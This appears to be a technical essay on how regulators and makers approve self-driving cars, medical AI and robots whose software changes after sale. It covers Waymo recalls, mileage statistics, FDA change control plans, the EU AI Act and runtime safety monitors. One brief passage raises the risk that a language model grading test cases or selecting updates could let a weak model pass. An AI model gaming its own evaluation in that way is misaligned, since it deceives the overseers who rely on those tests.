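*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether to release a new software version. Specialists assess each candidate against twelve criteria, including simulated collisions, cybersecurity and how often the cars block traffic. A committee of senior managers uses their reports to make a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, send the new version to a few cars first, or exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company repeats this analysis before every safety-relevant software update.

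Under this approach, the company still needs the evidence but keeps it internal. Waymo's board approves one configuration of hardware and software for one use at discrete points in time, as the first premise describes. The authority has to trust that the evidence for each version is good, and Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets a version must meet.

Approving the organisation is reasonable for a maker that retrains offline and has a long record. It doesn't help much with a car that learns as it drives, because there is no candidate version for a board to review. The company could review the learning procedure, but it would still need a reason to trust what the procedure produced.

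### The comparison with human drivers

A teenager who passes a driving test keeps learning for decades without being tested again. The test takes less than an hour and is almost no guide to how likely the candidate is to kill someone. If a person can keep a licence while changing, it seems inconsistent to refuse one to a machine because it changes.

A short driving test is enough for people because the examiner already knows that nearly every candidate can tell a child from a litter bin and wants to avoid a crash. The test only has to check a few added skills. Insurers also have long records showing that drivers, on average, get safer with experience. Nobody has such records for a procedure that lets cars learn on the road. The procedure might improve a car for a year and then make it worse, for example if the car learns from thousands of uneventful trips that it can follow other vehicles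 more closely.

People pick up that habit too, but most limit it because they fear injury and the police. Each person also learns it separately, whereas a shared learning procedure could teach the same bad habit to every car that drives in similar traffic.

An authority might license the learning procedure if thousands of cars learned individually in a restricted setting and their crash rates fell predictably over several years. It would then know about learning cars some of what it already knows about people learning to drive. At present carmakers freeze their driving models, so this evidence doesn't exist, and gathering it on public roads would need some other safeguard.

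### When only a few numbers can change

Retraining a network with a million parameters plainly makes a new version, but adjusting one number may not. If the maker has tested every value the number can take, learning keeps the system within a range that the approval already covers.

The warehouse cart stops when its tiny network's score is above 0.3. If the maker lets the cart lower that threshold in service, to a minimum of 0.1, but never raise it, the cart will still stop for everything it stopped for at approval. At 0.1 it will also stop for the crouching worker, whose score is 0.2. The maker has to check the extra stops, since a cart that brakes constantly may drop its load or block an aisle, but can do so by testing a few threshold settings before sale.

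Now suppose the threshold can also rise, because workers are tired of needless stops and keep telling the cart to go. At 0.75 the cart no longer stops for an adult 1.7 metres tall, whose score is 0.7, so changing one parameter is enough to undo the approval. Whether an approval can cover such changes depends on whether somebody can work out the worst setting in advance. Having few parameters makes this easier but does not guarantee it.

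The objection therefore succeeds for functions such as a controller that tunes three gains within fixed limits, provided the maker also tests the tuning as it runs, but it fails for most learned perception. Engineers can adapt a large network by freezing most of it and training a small added part, but that part may still have thousands of parameters, far too many to test in every combination. Medical device regulators have turned the idea of approving a range of changes into a formal procedure, the predetermined change control plan.

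### Updates that break what used to work

A new software version can lose abilities that its predecessor had, so evidence about the old version may not carry over. A Waymo recall from December 2025 is a well-documented example. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

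The cars already had a feature for staying out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo had received 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions.

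The engineers had changed one function, but the failure appeared in another that nobody had meant to change. The recall report doesn't specify whether the change in prediction came from retraining, which can also alter functions unintentionally.

A *negative flip* is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. Suppose a self-driving taxi passes 950 of 1,000 test scenarios and its updated version passes 970. The update may have fixed 40 of the 50 failures and introduced 20 new ones. The new version is better on average, but 20 of its 30 failures are in situations that the old version handled correctly and where passengers and the police have learned to rely on the taxi.

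*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures negative flips in publicly downloadable language models. Sheng and Lu gave an older and a newer version the same questions and had each version always choose its most probable next word, to remove chance from the answers. Their main analysis covers five pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

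| Test | Tasks the older versions solved | Of those, tasks the newer versions failed | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 programming tasks | 43 to 125, depending on the pair | 10 to 17 | 8% |
| 500 programming tasks | 121 to 296, depending on the pair | 17 to 40 | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the fewest failures and the most solved tasks, so the true losses were at least that large for every pair. In one example, a function had to count collisions when *n* cars drive each way along a road. The older model correctly answered *n* × *n*, but the newer model answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is wrong.

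Low confidence in the old model's answers did not fully explain which ones flipped, and it explained less as tasks got harder. A maker therefore can't protect old abilities by retesting only the cases where the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in probabilities between versions. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates, but some worked well enough to support a trial scheme that sends risky questions back to the old model. A car would have to run two models to do the same.

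The percentages don't transfer to vehicles, because successive language models can differ much more than two weekly versions of a pedestrian detector, and a maker of safety equipment would test for losses that a chatbot company might accept. But the results show that a better average is weak evidence that a system has kept a particular ability.

Developers can reduce the losses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives two usual methods: distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one, and ensembles, which combine several models. Some researchers also train the new model under a limit on negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains one reason these methods can hold back improvement.

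Suppose a detector scores an object 5.0 as a pedestrian and 2.0 as a cyclist, a margin of 3.0. The developers add a category for scooter riders, and the same object scores 4.6 as a scooter rider. The margin is now 0.4, so a slight shift in training can make the detector call the pedestrian a scooter rider. Training can protect the old margins, but the model may then learn the new category less well.

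Losses are much larger when a model trains only on new data and suffers catastrophic forgetting. In a standard experiment from 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained a network on handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. By the end it recognised only the last pair, so its accuracy over all ten digits was about 20%. The same network reached 98% when trained on all the digits together.

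They also tested a version in which the network only had to tell odd digits from even ones, which is closer to a detector that keeps the same job in new surroundings. Accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Holding the most important parameters near their old values raised it only to about 64%, but mixing in artificial examples of the earlier digits raised it to about 96%.

The experiment is deliberately harsh, since cars on real roads don't encounter one kind of object for a month and then never again. It suggests that systems forget largely because the old data is missing from their training. A maker that retrains offline can keep its old images and mix them with the new ones. A car that learns as it drives through its first winter would have to store or recreate enough summer driving data to train on, and check that this had prevented forgetting.

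### How many miles a new version needs

The 3/*n* rule for failure-free hours also works for miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

```
n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles
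```

*Driving to Safety*, an influential RAND analysis by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard a driverless car should meet. It calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to show that they met it. A single car that had learned on its own, and so was the only one of its kind, would need about 1,250 years. These times have hardly changed, since NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025.

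Large fleets have made the distance more practical to cover. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks, but the software changes much sooner. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) finds three software versions in federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and one version may include several releases. The school-bus recall mentions releases on 20 August and 5 November 2025, so releases in that period were at most 11 weeks apart.

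In 11 weeks at 4 million miles a week, a version would drive 44 million miles. If nobody died, the maker could be 95% confident only that the version's death rate was below 6.8 per 100 million miles, about six times the average for human drivers.

The new version needs fewer miles of its own if some of the previous version's mileage counts. Suppose the previous version drove 200 million miles without a death. The new version then needs 275 million miles (69 weeks of driving) if none of that counts, 175 million (44 weeks) if half counts, and 75 million (19 weeks) if all of it counts.

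A maker that updates regularly also has to discount the record at each update. If half carries over every time, a mile driven by the version before last counts as a quarter of a new mile, and a mile driven by the version before that counts as an eighth. With 44 million miles per version, the discounted total can never exceed 44 + 22 + 11 + … = 88 million. The table shows the same calculation for other update intervals, still at 4 million miles a week.

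| Time between updates | Miles per version | Most the record can reach if half carries over each time | Share that must carry over to reach 275 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 million | 8 million | 98.5% |
| 11 weeks | 44 million | 88 million | 84% |
| 1 year | 208 million | 416 million | 24% |

At half value, a fleet that updates once a year can show that it meets the human rate, but one that updates every 11 weeks never can.

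These figures assume no deaths, regardless of fault. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

If authorities insisted on 275 million miles of evidence, they also could not approve a car whose software never changes, because no maker has that much evidence when it applies for its first approval. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety and that developers need other methods. In practice, authorities rely on safety cases, and much of the evidence in those comes from simulation. For offline retraining, the relevant time is therefore how long it takes to rerun the tests and review the results.

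Road evidence also accumulates much faster for outcomes more common than death. At the human average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 44 million miles would produce about 34. If a version caused only 7, 11 weeks of data would be enough to show clearly that it was safer than human drivers. Showing that an update was no worse than its predecessor would be much harder. If the true rate stayed at 7 injuries per 44 million miles, a count of 10 or more would still occur about one time in six, so an update that raised injuries by 40% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

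The premise about time is therefore strongest for in-service learning, where the system uses each change before anyone can test it. For offline retraining, the premise holds for deaths and for moderate losses of safety that only show up on the road, but not for anything a maker can test in a good simulation.

### How much of the old record should count

Counting half the old mileage was an arbitrary choice. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to calculate how much an assessor can justify counting. They use a Bayesian method, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor rarely has beliefs about every possible failure rate, so the method requires only a few and assumes the worst case consistent with them.

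In their example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the car needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

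After version A has driven 69 million clean miles, the maker replaces it with version B. The number of miles B then needs to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% matters a lot because old mileage can't reduce it. The worst case then has three possibilities, shown below with starting weights that add up to 100. Clean miles reduce the weight of any possibility in which the car that drove them is dangerous.

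| Possibility | At the start | After 69 million miles in A | After 19 million more in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the developers' goal | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 10 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| A is nearly perfect and B is slightly worse than human drivers | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Confidence that B is as safe as a human driver | 89% | 94% | 95% |

Driving A for longer would halve the second row again but leave the third unchanged, because the third row covers the case where A is safe. Only driving B can reduce the third row. At 80% confidence, that row starts at 20 instead of 1, and the old record helps so little that assessing B from scratch would take less testing, provided the assessor had the same 90% confidence in B's design as in A's.

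The method shows where the difficulty lies, but the 99% has to come from somewhere else, such as rerunning every known scenario on both versions. Before the school-bus release, Waymo presumably had good reasons to think the new software was no worse than the old, and in most respects it may have been better. A realistic figure would have to reflect how often past updates had broken something, which makers know but seldom publish.

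Waymo uses a less formal version of the same idea. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo's reviews combine tests of the new configuration with data from earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant", and the company judges which data qualify.

A fixed safety mechanism, such as a simple emergency stop, might justify reusing more of the safety evidence from earlier versions. If the mechanism prevents most crashes, the overall crash rate might stay roughly constant as the learned part changes. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because a new learned part makes different mistakes, and the mechanism may not catch those as well.

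Makers can also gather evidence while limiting the harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a fleet starts small and grows as failure-free driving raises a conservative estimate of its safety. Suppose a new version goes to 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Even if it were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would be expected to cause only about 0.02 deaths in the first week. But 200,000 miles without a death show only that the rate is below about 1,500 deaths per 100 million miles. A staged release therefore protects well against gross errors but provides almost no evidence about the death rate.

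### Frozen models in a changing world

A maker could avoid these problems by never changing the software, but the approval could still become outdated. The evidence behind it comes from a particular version in a particular environment, and the environment changes regardless of what the maker does.

Medicine has some of the best measurements of this drift, because hospitals record what happened to each patient. In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven models to predict kidney injury, using admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and applied them unchanged to the next nine years of admissions. The models remained about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This would have made little difference to a doctor using them to decide which patients to see first, but a hospital that treated everyone above a fixed risk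 would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

A broader comparison by Daniel Vela and colleagues (2022) applied four common types of model to 32 data sets, from fields including weather, transport and hospital operations. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of cases. These models made forecasts from tables of figures, so the result doesn't show how fast a camera-based detector would decline, since the appearance of pedestrians changes less from year to year than demand for hospital beds.

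Public records on driverless cars describe incidents but contain few measurements. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned freeway construction zones. In May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It doesn't link the problem to any particular update, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022.

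These incidents may not be drift in the strict sense. Construction zones existed when Waymo tested the cars, and the weakness may have been there from the start, until a particular closure exposed it. But the incidents do show that a road can become unsafe overnight for a car whose software hasn't changed.

The statistical methods for carrying evidence between versions also work for changes in the environment. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer. They criticize assessors' tendency to either reuse such evidence in full or discard it. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

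After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the earlier winter raises this to 89.9%, as would about 120 more summer scenarios. Each winter scenario therefore counts, on average, for roughly an eighth of a summer one, even though the software is identical and summer is probably easier. Further winter driving adds less and less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work.

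Freezing a system also prevents its maker from fixing faults it discovers in service. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents, began installing new software on 16 June, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but its cars entered another closure in November. Each fix creates a version with little road mileage, while leaving the old version in place would keep a known danger on the road. An authority therefore has to decide which changes to allow and how much evidence to require.

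## Approving changes in advance

American medical device law lets the FDA authorise some future changes together with the device. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists possible later changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance is advisory, but the law behind it is binding. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that plans are optional and that the law covers every type of device, with or without AI.

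Without a plan, a maker generally has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA took a median of 142 days to clear an AI device in 2025, according to the *2025 Year in Review* by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. At that pace, a maker that retrained its model every three months would still be waiting for clearance of one version when the next was ready.

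### What a plan contains

Suppose a company sells software that checks head scans in emergency departments for bleeding, so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bleeds it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag. The company wants to retrain the model twice a year.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the head-scan software |
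|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether they are automatic and the same everywhere | Retrain every six months on new scans from the same types of scanner, and give every hospital the same version |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks | Test on scans that the developers have never seen, with minimum figures for sensitivity and specificity |
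| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests limit the risks | Fewer missed bleeds, but perhaps more false alarms that delay other patients |

The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It expects makers to compare every new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that the maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a computer crash during the test.

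A plan therefore extends the FDA's approval from one version to every version that results from a listed change and passes the agreed tests. The maker still needs new evidence for each change, but it gathers and judges that evidence itself. This is similar to approving the organisation instead of the product, except that the FDA has agreed the tests beforehand and can enforce them. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

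Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already been updated under a pre-approved plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol also required comparing it with the previous version in patient subgroups, to confirm that performance had not dropped by more than an accepted margin in any of them. The model stays frozen between updates, so this was offline retraining.

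### Automatic changes and changes at single sites

The FDA calls a change automatic if software makes it without human review, and also calls this "continuous learning". It will consider plans for automatic changes case by case. It suggests that makers set limits on such changes and discuss them with the agency before applying.

The guidance allows devices to adapt continuously during use, but the FDA also expects each change to pass its tests before it takes effect. A device could do both if it automatically tested each change between training and use. This would add a release step, so the device would not be learning in service in the strict sense. The maker could instead test the whole permitted range before sale, as with the warehouse cart whose stopping threshold may fall to 0.1 but never rise. None of the FDA's six hypothetical devices learns automatically, so makers have no official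 example to follow.

Plans can also allow versions to differ between hospitals or patients, if the maker explains which local conditions justify the difference. In one FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The labelling must describe these local versions so that a doctor who changes hospitals can learn that the same product may behave differently there.

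### What falls outside a plan

A change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA generally wants it to stay within the approved indications as well, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The agency's examples show how narrow this can be:

- **Patient monitor.** The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict a patient's collapse before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can claim this ability.
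- **Skin checker.** The plan allows new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use without a doctor.
- **Ventilator software.** The plan allows the retraining, but the maker has to use a different method of establishing the right answers from the one in its protocol. It probably has to apply again, even though the change itself was on the list.

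The ventilator example matters most for testing, because makers who could change how they establish the right answers after authorisation could make a weak model pass. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) identifies a newer form of this problem, in which a language model grades the test cases or selects the updates. A 2026 FDA discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate such a grader, but does not specify what evidence is needed for an update the grader selects.

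### How many devices have a plan

Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, adds that 72% of the 43 publicly reported all four elements that the researchers looked for. A public summary can omit parts of a plan that the FDA has seen, so the 72% figure measures disclosure, not the quality of the plans.

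Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (17%), and Innolitics found them for 30 of 295 from 2025 (10%). Together that is 58, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the researchers must have identified plans or devices differently. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found plans for 12 of 86 devices from April to June 2026 (14%).

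One possible reason is that makers have to prepare a lot of material in advance without knowing whether the plan will speed up their changes, as the law firm Ropes & Gray observed. For some changes to their own devices, makers can instead use a shorter FDA application. Innolitics counted 12 of these applications in the same three months, for changes such as new outputs and patient groups.

There is no well-documented case of an authorised device that learns in service. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. They also report that marketed devices are generally locked, and that makers have to validate changes even when an authorised plan covers them.

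### Testing one update

Suppose the head-scan plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. A common formula for this lower bound, where *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of scans with a real bleed, is:

```
lower bound = p − 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

| Scans with a bleed | Flagged | Observed sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
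|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 90% | 87.4% | Passes |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 84.1% | Fails |

The smaller test fails because 90 out of 100 is a plausible result even for a model that detects only 84.5% of bleeds. Small tests also make it hard for good updates to pass. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 94% of the time with 500 bleeds, but only about 45% with 100.

The plan has to specify the formula as well as the threshold. If the maker uses a one-sided bound, the multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645, and the lower bound for the small test rises to 85.07%, which passes. The plan also has to set a minimum specificity, since software that flagged every scan would have a sensitivity of 100%.

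The main difficulty is collecting positive cases. If 2% of scans show a bleed, a test with 500 bleeds needs about 25,000 scans. A company that serves many hospitals can manage this, but testing a version for a single hospital is difficult. A hospital that sees 40 bleeds a year would take twelve and a half years to collect 500, and would probably have replaced its scanners by then.

The maker has to derive the figure of 85% from how much harm a missed bleed causes and how likely a radiologist is to read the scan in time anyway, since nothing in the formula justifies it. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers this kind of analysis. In 2026 a supplement, ISO/TS 24971-2, added guidance on machine learning. According to ISO (2026), it covers risks specific to AI and how to apply the ISO 14971 process to them, but excludes devices that use large language models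 or generative AI.

### How small losses add up

Now suppose the plan sets no fixed minimum and only requires each version to be at most 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last. If every update loses the full 2 points, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% after ten updates, even though each update met the rule. Testers could easily miss a smaller loss, such as half a point per update, because sensitivity measured on 500 bleeds typically varies by more than a point by chance. Over ten updates, that loss adds up to 5 points.

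Statisticians call the gradual loss of quality over a series of approved updates *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving updates. Quality regularly eroded under rules with no guarantee on error rates. Two rules designed to control these errors limited the erosion without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved.

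A simple remedy is to compare every version with the original. If no version may be more than 2 points worse than the first, the total loss can't exceed 2 points, apart from test errors. The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the last one has this effect if the comparison with the original has its own pass mark. The FDA also applies the idea to competing products. Most makers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reports that if the older device has a plan for changes, makers must compare their device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, makers can also use that version for the comparison.

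The Fibresolve update had fixed targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, but its subgroup results were compared with those of the previous version. Small losses for one group, such as women under 50, could therefore add up over several updates while the overall figures stayed on target.

Comparing each new version of a model with a fixed baseline requires careful rules. Afdideh and colleagues tested software that decides whether to approve each retrained version of a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original model's sensitivity was 0.723, and the rules allowed a drop of 0.015, to 0.708. When a version scored 0.702, the software sent it for clinical review, although the score was above the absolute minimum. But it approved the next version, which scored 0.697, so the rules did not hold every version to the tolerance.

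The original's old score can also be misleading when conditions change. Suppose hospitals buy clearer scanners, and the original model would now detect 94% of bleeds instead of 90%. A retrained version that detects 91% looks better than the old figure but is worse than the original model on the new scans. The maker therefore needs to keep the original model and run it on the new scans as well. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep worked only if the data did not shift over time, and looks for rules that allow for shifts.

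### How bad updates get through

Even a well-designed test sometimes passes a bad update by chance. Suppose the chance is 5% each time, and the maker proposes 20 bad updates, each with an independent test. The chance that at least one passes is:

```
1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64
```

This 64% is a worst case, because most makers don't propose 20 bad updates in a row. If only four of the 20 are bad, the chance is about 19%. The bad versions that pass tend to be only slightly too weak. In the head-scan test with 500 bleeds, a model that detected only 80% of them would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. But when a weak version passes, it becomes the one in use, and the next update may only have to match it.

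A remedy is to set a limit on the total chance of error and spend less of it on each update. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prove that this limits the chance of ever releasing a bad version, however many updates there are and however the developers choose them. Their formula gives the update numbered *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². Applied to the head-scan software with a lifetime limit of 5%, it gives these figures:

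| Update | Permitted chance of passing a bad version | Bleeds needed if the version scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | About 130 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | About 210 |
| 10th | 0.03% | About 420 |
| 20th | 0.008% | About 520 |

The number of cases needed grows slowly, but each update requires new test data, because reusing a test set undermines the guarantee, as it does in aviation. Sun and colleagues give an extreme example in which an updated system answers every stored test case correctly but gets other data wrong. Over 20 updates, the head-scan company would need about 400,000 new scans, including about 8,000 with bleeds.

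Sun and colleagues avoided this cost by simulating their data. This suits the systems they tested, which were AI agents that run statistical tests, for example to check whether two medicines deliver the same dose to the body. The target was a false positive rate of at most 5%. The rate reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other without the checks, and stayed at or below 4.5% with them. The method is less practical for medical images, which are harder to simulate.

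*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses similar shrinking limits and reduces the labelling work. If the old and new versions give the same answer on a scan, they are both right or both wrong, so the scan doesn't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 300 of 25,000 scans, radiologists need to check only those 300. Checking them shows whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not whether either is good enough, so a plan would still need occasional full tests.

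*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) sets the looser goal of limiting the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. With a 10% limit, up to two bad updates could be expected among 20 accepted ones. This may be acceptable for software whose developers can easily undo a mistake, but for head scans, a limit on the chance of releasing any bad version is more appropriate.

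### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. They need a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change after sale that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Changes to systems that continue to learn after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

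The Act also requires makers of learning systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The head-scan software could create such a loop if radiologists examined flagged scans more closely and found small bleeds there that they would miss elsewhere. If the model then learned from their reports, its training data would support its flags but include few of the bleeds it had missed.

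| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Law, with non-binding guidance on the details | Binding regulation |
| Content | Three parts, with detailed questions in the guidance | A description in the technical documentation |
| Learning after sale | The FDA considers it case by case | Allowed for explicitly, if the maker determined the changes in advance |
| Status | In use | Duties for high-risk systems postponed |

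*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a maker must define the planned changes, so a statement like "We will retrain on new data" may not be enough. Medical devices in the EU must also meet the Medical Devices Regulation, and Afdideh and colleagues report that no EU instrument yet has an equivalent to the FDA's plan. A change that the AI Act exempts could therefore still need approval under device law.

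Companies have some time before these questions become urgent. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

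### Could the method work for vehicles and robots?

A plan helps only where changes need approval, so it would be of little use to American carmakers. In countries with type approval, UN Regulation No. 156 leaves the maker to judge whether an update affects the approval. A plan could replace much of that judgement with tests agreed in advance, including separate pass marks for detecting groups such as children. This would be a clear improvement for retrained pedestrian detectors. The EU AI Act doesn't provide this route for cars, because its high-risk duties don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles.

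Changes to a self-driving car would be harder to test than changes to medical imaging software. The software's output doesn't alter the scan, so a maker can run a new version on thousands of stored scans. When a car brakes earlier or changes lane, it alters what its sensors record next and how other drivers react. A maker can therefore use stored recordings to test how well the car detects objects, but needs simulation or a track to test how it drives.

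The pass marks are also stricter when no radiologist checks the result. The hospital shuttle's safety case allowed one late detection in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. To keep the lifetime chance of releasing a bad version within 5%, the first retrained detector would have to complete about 3,500 staged approaches without a late detection, and the twentieth about 9,500. A maker could run that many with recordings or in simulation, but hardly on a test track every month. Fatal crashes are too rare to test for, so a plan for cars would have to rely on substitutes such as late detections and hard braking.

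A sensible plan for approving changes to a self-driving car in advance would cover narrow changes, such as retraining a detector on more pictures of people in dark coats, with the speed limits and operational design domain unchanged. Adding freeways would require a new application, as adding a new group of patients does for a medical device.

Surgical robots are medical devices, so their makers can already use the FDA's plans for approving changes in advance. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' white paper, supports this for technologies that learn or improve step by step. It predicts that the plans will speed up improvements without weakening oversight. That depends on tests that include the surgeon, because a robot that holds tissue more firmly after an update might do better on recorded operations and still surprise a surgeon used to the old grip.

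For factory and warehouse robots, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That assessment would be a natural time to approve a plan for later changes. The warehouse cart's adjustable threshold would be an easy first case, but each new version of a large detector would have to pass a test before the cart used it around people.

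## Safety limits that do not depend on the learned part

The approval methods described so far require new evidence whenever the learned part changes. Engineers can instead let that part change and base the safety claim on a simpler part that doesn't. In *runtime assurance*, a simpler, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to restrict what the learned controller may do without having to verify the whole controller.

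### A robot that can stop in time

Suppose a wheeled factory robot travels at 2 m/s. A laser scanner on its front detects anything solid, and a separate safety circuit applies the brakes if something is too close. The circuit takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s².

```
distance while reacting = 2 × 0.3      = 0.6 m
distance while braking  = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m
total                                  = 1.6 m
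```

The circuit has to act when an obstacle is 1.6 metres away, plus a margin for scanner error. The route planner may be a neural network that retrains itself every night. Even if it learned to steer straight at a wall, the robot would still stop, because the 1.6 metres depends only on the speed, the reaction time and the brakes.

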